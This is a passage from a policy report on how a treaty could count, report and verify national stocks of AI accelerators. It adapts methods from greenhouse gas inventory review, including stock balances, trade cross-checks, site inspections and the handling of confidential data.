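| Older | 60,000 | 1.0 | 60,000 | ±10% (6,000) |
| Newer | 30,000 | 2.5 | 75,000 | ±10% (7,500) |
| Total | 90,000 | 1.5 on average | 135,000 | ±7% (9,600) |

The Tier 2 estimate gives the country fewer chips than the Tier 1 estimate but 35% more computing power. It falls within the Tier 1 range, so the first estimate was imprecise but not wrong. If a treaty capped the country at 120,000 H100-equivalents, the Tier 1 estimate could not show whether it had complied, but the Tier 2 estimate would show that it had exceeded the cap, since even the bottom of the Tier 2 range is about 125,000.

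The 7% figure holds only if the two errors are independent. If the same careless operators left out a tenth of each type, the errors would add up to 13,500, or 10% of the total.

At Tier 3 the registry would list each chip's serial number, type, owner and location. If auditors picked 300 entries at random and found every chip at its listed location, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries were false. This test would not detect unregistered chips, so inspectors and intelligence services would have to look for those.

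Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways of keeping track of chips after the first count. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could locate new chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. American policymakers are increasingly interested in using such methods to detect smuggling, Tavenner says in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

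### Turning sales and trade records into chips

A Tier 1 estimate is harder than it sounds because few records give the number of chips. To work out who owns the world's accelerators, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts mostly from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre sales, and analysts estimate how much each buys.

Dividing spending by an average price introduces an error, because the largest customers pay less. If they have a share $h$ of the market and a discount $d$, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the average buyer, is:

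$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

Large buyers with half the market and a discount of 5 to 10% get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending would buy at the average price, and Epoch AI corrects for this. If a country's companies are all small buyers, they pay more than the average price, so a compiler who used that average would overestimate their chips by about 3 to 5%.

Customs records add other difficulties. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, one of the world's main chip makers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there. A compiler relying only on trade figures would misjudge South Korea's chip industry. Accelerators also often cross borders inside servers, which customs officers record as computers, so the compiler would have to estimate how many servers contained accelerators, and of which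 type.

Export licences give numbers of chips, but a licence is only permission to ship. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that chip firms had asked to sell. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that documents released by Congress list major orders as "not shipped". A compiler who entered the approvals as imports would have counted several hundred thousand chips that may never have reached China.

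### What a data centre operator could report

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, has already published some of what a Tier 2 return would contain. Epoch AI uses the number of chips and the power capacity that the company disclosed to American regulators:

| End of year | Chips | Power capacity (megawatts) | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 | 1,321 |
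| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 | 1,440 |

The last column works like the implied emission factor in climate review. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or nearly 1,500 with its share of the server and other computing equipment. The low figure for 2022 suggests a mixture of weaker chips, and the later figures suggest a fleet of mostly H100s or similar chips. If an operator declared only older accelerators but needed 2,000 watts for each, a reviewer would have good reason to ask why.

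CoreWeave disclosed that it had 850 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, but not how many chips it had. Epoch AI assumed that the company bought roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It ran 10,000 random simulations and estimated a fleet of about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Counting each chip as one H100-equivalent would have understated the total by 36%.

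Two other calculations support the estimate. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Applying the ratio of computing power to electricity at another large data centre gives 734,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 6% below the estimate but outside its 90% interval. The interval is probably too narrow, since the simulation leaves out some possible errors, such as a wrong assumption about which chips the company bought. A government could avoid this guesswork by requiring CoreWeave to report the chips it owns.

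Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to its ownership data, could be a model for the declaration form. The data give quarterly purchases and cumulative totals by owner, manufacturer and type of chip. A government would also need to know which building the chips were in, how many were running or in storage, how many had left and where they had gone.

### Which operators need the better method?

A country could choose tiers as it does for emissions, with better methods for the operators that contribute most to the total. Ownership is so concentrated that few operators would need them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A registry for a few companies would cover most American compute, while universities and small firms could send simpler returns.

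Ranking operators by size alone would be risky, however, because Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips appear to pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. A better ranking would multiply each holder's share by its uncertainty, as in the IPCC's Approach 2. A small cloud company whose stock could be half or double the declared figure may then need a registry before a large company with good records does.

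### Checking the total against supply

The coal country compared its power stations' fuel with the amount it had mined and imported. The equivalent for chips is a stock balance:

$$\text{closing stock} = \text{opening stock} + \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports} - \text{retirements}$$

Suppose the country whose data centres reported 135,000 H100-equivalents began the year with 72,000, made none, imported 85,000, exported 14,000 and scrapped 5,000. By this count it should have ended the year with 138,000, about 2% more than the data centres reported.

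If the opening stock and the imports are each uncertain by 10%, the balance is uncertain by about 11,000 H100-equivalents. Combined with the uncertainty of 9,600 in the data centre returns, this could produce a gap of up to 15,000, or 11% of the stock, by chance. An exact match would be suspicious, as it is in energy statistics.

Reviewers should balance each type of chip separately. A surplus of 2,500 older chips and a shortage of 1,000 newer ones would cancel out in H100-equivalents, although both might need an explanation.

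Retirements also need evidence, because burnt coal is gone but a chip that one company removes may end up in another country. In its estimate for CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2022 fleet went out of service in 2023, and that the company will retire no chips in 2026 because older ones are still in demand. A treaty could require operators to prove that they had destroyed a chip before it counted as retired. Without that proof, the chip would count as still in the country or as exported.

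Production is zero for most countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory. The treaty would have to specify the step at which a chip counts as produced. The end of packaging would be a sensible choice, because the number of finished accelerators is fixed by then. Outsiders could check production one step earlier with the method described in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, which compares the parts needed for the estimated chip sales with independent estimates of how many parts the industry supplied.

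Trade records are easier to check than the stock itself because two governments record every legal shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz says the gap is consistent with smuggling. Such a gap can also arise if two customs offices classify goods differently or disagree about their origin, so reviewers should ask for an explanation before alleging smuggling.

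The same balance works for a single company. Epoch AI mentions the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that authorities have been investigating for more than two years whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

### Testing the balance on Epoch AI's figures

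Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, but these figures appear to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which would make the total about 20 million. Even specialists can confuse chips with H100-equivalents, so a declaration should always state both.

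Combining this total with Epoch AI's other figures gives the following breakdown for the end of 2025:

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest American firms | 14.3 | Sales data, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 | Company filings |
| xAI | 0.55 | Capacity of its data centres |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | 1.1 | Nvidia's revenue from China, estimates of Huawei's output |
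| Others and unknown | 3.4 | What remains |

The first three rows add up to about 15.7 million, so Epoch AI's figures agree with the total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Some of these chips have been traced only loosely, because the five largest firms' share depends heavily on analysts' estimates. For example, the estimate for Google's own accelerators is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The figures are also cumulative sales, with few deductions for scrapped chips.

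The last row matters most to a government trying to compile a national figure. According to Epoch AI, much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Some of their projects are what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", data centres that governments promote to build national capacity, though companies generally own them. Nvidia made 15% of its data centre revenue from this category in 2025, and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Outsiders would learn a lot from these countries' declarations.

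China is a harder test, because its balance has to include illegal imports. Epoch AI's figures give a rough version in millions of H100-equivalents, with "NE" for "not estimated", as in an emissions inventory:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening stock before 2022 | NE |
| Huawei's production and legal imports from AMD | 0.7 |
| Legal imports from Nvidia | 0.4 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2024 and 2025 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
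| Exports | Close to 0 |
| Retirements | NE |
| Closing stock, end of 2025 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

If China's government declared only legal purchases, it would report 1.1 million and leave out between a fifth and three-fifths of the country's stock. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, mostly under "others and unknown", so counting them as China's raises its share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%.

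This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of about 10% from customs and production data. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI made both estimates, they cover different periods, and the range for smuggling is so wide that almost any plausible customs figure would have fitted.

### Chips that foreigners own or rent

Under the territorial rule for emissions, a country would count every accelerator in its data centres, whoever owned it. The choice of rule affects the result even for the largest countries:

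| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Over 70% in five companies | Just over 5% |
| Where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Where the performance of known AI supercomputers is located | About 75% | 15% |

The last row is from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large systems, which notes that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it. The three estimates also cover different periods and different parts of the stock, so not all of the variation comes from the rule. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the published data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

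Renting makes the choice of counting rule politically important. American export controls long restricted where a chip went but not who used it, so Chinese customers could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, as an investor explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). In late 2026 Washington extended its licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The extension, which Reuters says was meant to stop smuggling into China, does not recall chips already exported.

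Climate rules list fuel for international flights as a memo item outside every country's total. Treating accelerators rented across borders the same way would work badly, because a state could shrink its declaration by renting its chips to a foreign subsidiary.

A better rule would keep rented chips in the host country's total and add two memo items, one for capacity that foreigners rent in the country and one for capacity that its own companies rent abroad. If foreign customers rented 50,000 of the invented country's 135,000 H100-equivalents and its own companies rented 20,000 abroad, the country would declare 135,000 for the cap, and other states could calculate that it uses 105,000. The total would count each chip once, and reviewers could compare one country's memo items with another's, as they would compare imports with exports.

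The memo items would be less reliable than the total. Cloud companies know who pays them, but a customer in Singapore may be a subsidiary of a company in Beijing, or may resell the capacity. Climate rules accept a similar weakness in road transport, where countries use fuel sales to estimate how much fuel cars burn within their borders. Outside estimates could help with the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the capacity available to five leading AI developers, separately from the capacity they own.

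### Idle and stored chips

Coal in a stockpile has not yet produced any emissions, so the coal country subtracts additions to its stocks. A chip in a warehouse, however, could be running within weeks. If a treaty limits the compute a state has available, stored chips must count in full, so $s_i$ is set to 1 in the formula. The actual share in service would then be extra information for other states. If the treaty limited only running capacity, a government could stay under the cap while storing a large reserve, then start using it after leaving the agreement.

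Many chips are in transit or storage for ordinary reasons. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, which Epoch AI does not include in its ownership figures. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips reach a data centre and start working. A treaty should therefore require reports from chip makers, server builders and warehouses as well as data centres, and all of them should count their stock on the same day. Otherwise a shipment in transit at the end of the year might be counted twice or not at all.

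Broken chips are harder to account for. An operator could declare working chips as broken to reduce its total, and a reviewer who saw only the paperwork could not tell. Counting all chips until they are destroyed would slightly overstate a country's capacity, but operators would gain nothing by falsely declaring chips broken.

### Chips below the line

Epoch AI's sales data cover accelerators from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which Epoch AI says account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The data leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips because these companies make far fewer of them. That is reasonable for a global estimate, but a treaty with the same gap would give governments a reason to buy whichever chips were not on the list. A treaty should therefore define the chips it covers by what they can do rather than by who made them.

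Consumer graphics cards are the largest group near the boundary. Under the climate rules' 0.1% limit for all omitted sources together, the invented country could leave out 135 H100-equivalents. If a good gaming card counted as 0.3 H100-equivalents, 450 cards would reach that limit. Even a small country has many more gamers than that, and no country could sensibly ask them all to file returns. The invented country could use a Tier 1 method to estimate the number of cards from sales, and publish the result outside its total. It would include in the total only cards installed together in large numbers.

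A similar question is whether to count the chips in cars. Tesla runs its driving software on custom chips inside its vehicles, but Epoch AI counts only the company's data centre capacity. Car chips are of little use for training a large model, so there is a good argument for leaving them out. The treaty should say so explicitly, so that countries don't each decide for themselves.

### Choosing the unit

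The same chips can produce very different totals depending on the number format used to rate them. Suppose the newer chip in the example can do twice as many operations with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. An H100 has no 4-bit mode, so if each chip were rated by its fastest mode, the newer chip would count as 5.0 instead of 2.5, and the country's total would rise from 135,000 to 210,000. Epoch AI used 16-bit performance in an earlier estimate and has used 8-bit performance since.

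Any unit of this kind also ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated 8-bit performance as the H100, so it counts as 1.0, but it has more and faster memory and can serve many models faster. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where the speed of calculation is usually the limit. Ignoring memory could therefore matter less in a treaty mainly about training than in one that limits how many AI agents a country can run.

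No single number can be right for both purposes, so negotiators would have to choose one and publish a table of ratings for every country to use. Tesla said in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training but did not say how it had converted its chips, so outsiders cannot compare the figure with others. National greenhouse gas inventories list the tonnes of each gas as well as the carbon dioxide equivalent. If a compute inventory also listed the number of chips of each type, other states could recalculate the total in whatever unit they thought relevant.

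## Could a review team catch a false compute declaration?

A review modelled on greenhouse gas inventory reviews would probably catch careless mistakes in a compute declaration and omissions that left traces in trade or electricity records. It would probably miss a data centre that a government had kept out of every record it showed the team. To find such a site, reviewers would need the right to enter buildings without asking permission each time and to follow up evidence from outside the government.

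Suppose the invented country that declared 135,000 H100-equivalents has deliberately left out a data centre with another 15,000. A treaty could adapt the climate procedure as follows:

| Step | Climate review | Compute review |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Secretariat compares the figures with earlier years, other countries and outside data | The same, plus a comparison of each import with the exporter's record |
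| Written questions | Team sends them two weeks before the review week | The same |
| Provisional findings | Country has two weeks to clarify | The same |
| Right of reply | Country can add its own explanation to the report | The same |
| Site visit | Country must consent each time | Country consents once, by joining, and the team picks the sites |
| Outside evidence | No recommendation based on data the country cannot see | Such data may prompt a question or a visit, but cannot support a finding |
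| Unresolved issue | Prominent paragraph after three reviews | Notice to all parties after the first review |

### Checks, questions and replies

The trade records determine whether the automatic checks would flag the missing data centre. If customs officials had recorded all its chips, the stock balance would come to 153,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18,000 more than the country declared, and random errors would explain a gap of only about 16,000. If the import figures left out the same chips, the balance would look normal, but the exporting country would have recorded 15,000 more than the importing country. Comparing the two countries' records works only if the exporter reports too, and it cannot catch chips smuggled past both customs services.

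A government can also prepare for standard tests. Under the UNFCCC guidelines, countries can ask for the tools reviewers use. A government can run such tools to correct honest mistakes before submitting, or to keep changing a false declaration until it passes. A compute secretariat could publish its tests for format and completeness, and choose some of its other comparisons only after the declarations arrive.

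In its written questions, the team could ask for a sample of operators' purchase invoices and electricity bills. If the answers were inconsistent, it would still have to find out whether the government had lied or a company had lied to the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they should notice sooner than a foreign inspector would. A government would then look complicit unless it reported an undeclared data centre itself.

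Reviews of compute declarations should keep the inventory reviews' provisional findings and right of reply unchanged, because outside evidence can be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that until April 2026 some of Oracle's chips were also counted under "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A team that compared all countries' declarations with that total might have spent months looking for chips that did not exist.

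### Visits and secret evidence

A climate team on a visit follows the paper trail through government offices. A compute team would have to follow it to the server racks and count the chips. It would also have to choose the sites itself. Suppose 4 of the country's 20 declared data centres have false counts. If the team picks three sites at random, the probability that it visits at least one of the four is:

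$$1 - \frac{16}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} \times \frac{14}{18} \approx 51\%$$

If the government chose the three sites, the probability could be zero. Even random visits to declared sites would not find the data centre left off the list. The treaty would therefore have to let the team visit other buildings at short notice and for a stated reason.

A government might still refuse a visit. Climate reviewers already count a country's failure to respond against it, and a compute treaty could treat refused visits the same way. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection has a similar rule, under which states can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate is in violation.

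The ban on recommendations based on undisclosed data is harder to adapt. If a rival's intelligence service tells the team about the missing data centre but will not reveal how it knows, ignoring the tip may mean discarding the only evidence. The team could use the tip to decide where to look, then base its finding on what it saw there. A rival might invent tips to get foreigners into a sensitive building, so the treaty should limit the number of these visits and require more than one official to approve each one.

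Waiting for three reviews before highlighting an unresolved issue would be too slow for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues list ways states could respond to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe: ask for clarification, investigate one point closely, demand more intrusive checks, demand that certain clusters pause, or impose partial penalties. Reviewers could take the first two steps themselves, but member states should decide on the rest, much as nuclear inspectors report apparent violations to governments, which decide how to respond.

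### Which way would a government lie?

Whether a government gains by declaring too few chips or too many depends on how the treaty uses the figure. If reviewers replaced a bad declaration with a cautious estimate, as they did under Kyoto, whether that estimate should be high or low would also depend on how the treaty uses it.

Suppose the invented country cannot document its declaration, and the reviewers' own best estimate is 135,000 H100-equivalents. With Kyoto's factors for an uncertainty of 10 to 30%, the adjustments would be:

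| Use of the figure | Government gains by declaring | Factor | Adjusted figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 130,000 | Too few | 1.06 | 143,100 | 13,100 over the cap |
| Cap at 90% of opening stock | Too many | 0.94 | 126,900 | Cap of 114,210 instead of 121,500 |
| One vote per 1,000 H100-equivalents | Too many | 0.94 | 126,900 | 126 votes instead of 135 |

Applying the wrong factor would reward the country for its poor records. If the review team applied 0.94 under the fixed cap, the country's adjusted stock would be 126,900, so it would appear to comply although it probably doesn't. If the team applied 1.06 under the voting rule, the country would get 143 votes, eight more than for an honest declaration.

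If a treaty used the figure for both a cap and votes, the reviewers would have to calculate two adjusted figures. One advantage of such a treaty is that a government that exaggerated its stock to gain votes would also use up more of its cap. How much this helped would depend on whether the government valued votes or room under the cap more.

These factors only allow for error in an estimate of known chips, so they may be far too small if a whole category is missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If China declared only the 1.1 million that its companies had acquired legally, even Kyoto's largest factor, 1.37, would raise the figure to 1.5 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling to the legal chips gives about 1.8 million. Reviewers would need to estimate the smuggled chips separately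 and add them before applying any factor.

A rule that brings the treaty into force once its members hold a given share of the world's compute is the most awkward case. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and one state has 2 million of them. Its best lie depends on whether it has joined and on what it wants:

| Has the state joined? | Does it want the treaty in force? | Members' true share | State declares | Members' declared share |
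|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 59.5% | 2.4 million | 60.3% |
| Yes | No | 60.5% | 1.6 million | 59.7% |
| No | Yes | 59.5% | 1.6 million | 60.7% |
| No | No | 60.5% | 2.4 million | 59.3% |

In the middle two cases, a government may join to appear cooperative while hoping the treaty never takes effect, or stay out while hoping it binds its rivals.

No single adjustment would be cautious in all four cases. To choose one, reviewers would have to guess what the government wanted, and the climate guidelines forbid that kind of political judgement. If reviewers always lowered members' figures and raised outsiders', no state could bring the treaty into force by misreporting, but a state could still delay it by withholding its data. It would be better to use best estimates with no cautious factor and, much as Kyoto did, to settle the figures before states decide whether to join.

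### Correct and complete

Baker and colleagues separate the compute a state declares from any it does not. For declared uses, inspectors check that the state ran the models it says it ran and that these models comply with the rules. They then look for undeclared uses, which could be in known data centres, in hidden ones, or on a large number of chips spread over many places. Under a treaty that capped only hardware, inspectors could skip most of the checks on use, but they would still need to count the chips at each declared site and search for missing ones.

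A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95% of false counts at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre, and the system's real detection rate is about 30%. Baker and colleagues add that a state could combine several small violations, each too small to be caught by the check that covers it. They suggest giving each check a stricter threshold, such as half the overall threshold. If inspectors had to be able to detect 20,000 missing H100-equivalents overall, the site counts and the search for hidden chips would each have to be able to detect 10,000.

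Much of the technical work so far concerns declared compute. Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposals for AI agreements focus more on controlling monitored facilities than on finding hidden ones. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors can later check whether it matches the work the operator declared. The design does not cover finding undeclared compute.

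Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that all the declared material is there, and complete, meaning that the state has no undeclared material. Climate reviewers also check completeness, but they don't go looking for unreported power stations.

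Completeness is much harder to establish. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. For 75 of them, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any was undeclared. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, also reported in a 2026 statement that 75 states had the broader conclusion, and that the agency was still evaluating 63. A compute agency could likewise publish separate conclusions about declared chips and about all chips, so that nobody mistook an accurate count of declared chips for evidence that there were no others.

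The second conclusion can take a long time to reach, as it did in Iran's case. The IAEA found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, which had been part of a structured programme until the early 2000s. Iran had repeatedly either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. The inspectors used all the relevant information they had and reached their conclusion about two decades after the programme ended.

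### What could outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of leading AI chips to particular buildings. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, puts the traced share of the world's AI computing capacity at 26% on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44% by September, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

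The 15% is therefore out of date at best. It measures how much one research group, Epoch AI, had found in a search that concentrated on the largest sites, not the most that anyone could find. Epoch AI looks for sites in news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images. Most of the sites in its catalogue are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online, so the same methods might find a smaller share in a more secretive country. Epoch AI also warns that it may have missed many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

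The evidence for the second limit, that satellite detection may fail below about 10 megawatts, is weak. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample had none between 3.2 and 10, and the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller, which makes a limit of roughly this size plausible. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the site.

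Even with these doubts, the limit is a serious problem for strict treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals that would monitor or license computing above a certain speed. The lowest threshold is 16 H100s, and the other two are equivalent to about 50 and 500 H100s at 8-bit precision. A satellite search that works down to 10,000 H100-equivalents would not help enforce any of them. It would be more useful for checking a national cap of millions of H100-equivalents, since a state would need dozens of small sites to exceed it by much.

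Finding a data centre is also easier than measuring the compute inside it. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power capacity from its cooling equipment, and expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If a state declared 50,000 H100-equivalents at a site that held 65,000, the difference would fall within that margin. More documents can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from its own data on chip purchases, so its figure for a site's compute is not an independent check on those purchases.

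Estimates for a whole country can show that a declaration is implausible without showing where the missing chips are. ChinaTalk put China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting supply, and at about 2.8 million by estimating what the country's AI industry needs. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck. The first includes foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies use, which a territorial declaration would leave out. If China declared 1.1 million, reviewers would have reason to question it, but they could not assume that the other 1.6 million were hidden.

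### Help or inspection?

There is a good case for starting with a review that mainly helps governments count their accelerators. Many have probably never tried to count those on their territory, so their first declarations would contain plenty of honest mistakes. Mild consequences, as in the Paris Agreement, could encourage governments to take part and admit gaps. Reviewers would also learn how normal declarations go wrong, which they need to know before they can recognise a suspicious one.

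But reviewers' help is useful only to a government that wants to report the right figure. Even Greece, whose problem was administrative, answered the Kyoto Protocol's reviewers properly only after the enforcement branch took up its case. A government hiding accelerators for military reasons would have far more to lose by answering honestly than Greece did.

The IAEA has already carried out inspections on the necessary scale, with more than 3,000 at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but many of those sites would hold few AI chips. Visits to a few of the largest sites would cover a lot of compute. The five with the most have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents between them, according to Epoch AI.

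However, formal inspection powers do not guarantee access. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reported that it was overdue to verify even the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared. Inspection also poses risks to honest states. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

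A treaty could combine helpful review with inspection by making the level of checking depend on how much a false declaration would matter. Every state would get the review, while those with large compute stocks would also have to accept random site counts and visits to undeclared locations. Different people should do the two jobs, because officials will tell an adviser less if the same person may return as an inspector. A state that admitted a gap and had a plan to close it should not face an inspection for that reason alone. If reviewers found the gap themselves and the government could not explain it, they should pass the case to the inspectors.

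Inspectors could also talk to staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, whereas many of the technical devices they discuss do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Building and running a large data centre takes many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. How well this works depends on how many know about the violation, how loyal they are, and whether the state can punish them for speaking.

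### Who would the reviewers be?

The climate rules on reviewers' nationality and funding would not be enough for compute, because many of the experts work for the few American firms that own most of the world's AI compute. Several of these firms have data centres in many countries. Under the climate rules, a French engineer at Amazon could review Malaysia even if the team had to count chips in a data centre owned by Amazon or a competitor.

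A compute treaty would therefore need rules about reviewers' employers, shareholdings and recent contracts as well as their nationality. Chip makers' staff would have a conflict of interest almost everywhere, since their customers own the chips. A waiting period of, say, two years after leaving a company would help, but fewer people would be available and their knowledge of the hardware would go out of date. The treaty should also set up a common fund to pay all reviewers, to avoid the funding gaps that have made climate review teams hard to fill.

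The shortage may be less severe than it seems, because counting chips takes different skills from building AI models. A team would need accountants to trace purchases, customs specialists, engineers who understand power and cooling, and a few people who can identify accelerators and check that they work. Universities and public supercomputing centres employ some of these people, and training could produce more, as it has for climate review.

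Checking how chips were used would be harder to staff. According to calculations in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power behind the most advanced models. Since Americans could not review the United States, many of the best-qualified candidates for its review team would be Chinese, and many of those for China's team would be American. Rivals have checked each other before. Baker and colleagues note that American and Soviet inspectors verified nuclear agreements directly. Rival experts would be unlikely to overlook much, but each government would worry about what else they might learn. A treaty could at least give each team two leaders from third countries, who would decide which questions the rival experts could ask.

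## Can outside experts review figures that a state keeps secret?

Climate reviewers have examined confidential figures since 2004, so secrecy does not rule out expert review. But most of those figures come from industrial companies, and each figure usually covers a small part of a country's emissions. Countries report much less about their armed forces, and a compute inventory would depend far more on military figures than an emissions inventory does.

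### How climate reviewers handle confidential data

Under Article 12 of the climate convention, a country can designate information as confidential, and the secretariat must then merge it with other data before passing it on. This protects companies' secrets but can leave reviewers with nothing to check. Paragraphs 13 and 14 of the 2014 UNFCCC guidelines provide another option. Suppose a country has a single aluminium smelter, and the review team asks how much metal it produces. If the country says the figure is confidential, it should give its grounds, such as a law that protects business data. Once the reviewers have promised to keep the figure secret, the country submits it in a form that lets them judge the estimate. The reviewers remain bound by that promise after they leave the team.

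The detailed rules are in UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003), which governments adopted as an annex to decision 12/CP.9. Every reviewer signs an agreement to protect the data, and the secretariat keeps anyone with a known conflict of interest off the team. During a visit, the country can show reviewers the data under its own supervision and procedures. The review report may not contain confidential information. The secretariat's internal procedures, which UNFCCC has also published, cover details such as keeping documents in a locked filing cabinet and carrying them to another building in a sealed envelope.

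UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) updates these rules for reviews under the Paris Agreement:

| | Rules from 2003 | Paris Agreement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Paper only | Mostly electronic, in encrypted systems |
| Desk reviewers | Receive no confidential data | Can receive them electronically |
| Experts' access ends | After the visit or central review week | When the review is complete |
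| Copying by experts | Forbidden | Forbidden |

UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) found that only 13 countries had claimed confidentiality or merged figures to hide individual data between 2000 and 2002. Six did so for chemicals such as nitric acid, six for metals, and five for uses of fluorinated gases, which include making semiconductors. One country withheld data on its production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. When only a few factories make a product, a national figure can reveal what one of them produces. Merging three producers' figures hides each of them fairly well, but if there are only two, either can subtract its own output from the total to learn the other's.

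The secretariat expected confidential data to increase once there were rules to protect them. In 2013, 17 of 44 countries submitted some, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013). Some countries were also declaring more categories confidential, often citing national law. When a country withheld the data behind those estimates, reviewers working in Bonn found the categories very difficult to check. Without a smelter's output, for example, they could not calculate its implied emission factor.

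### What countries report about their armed forces

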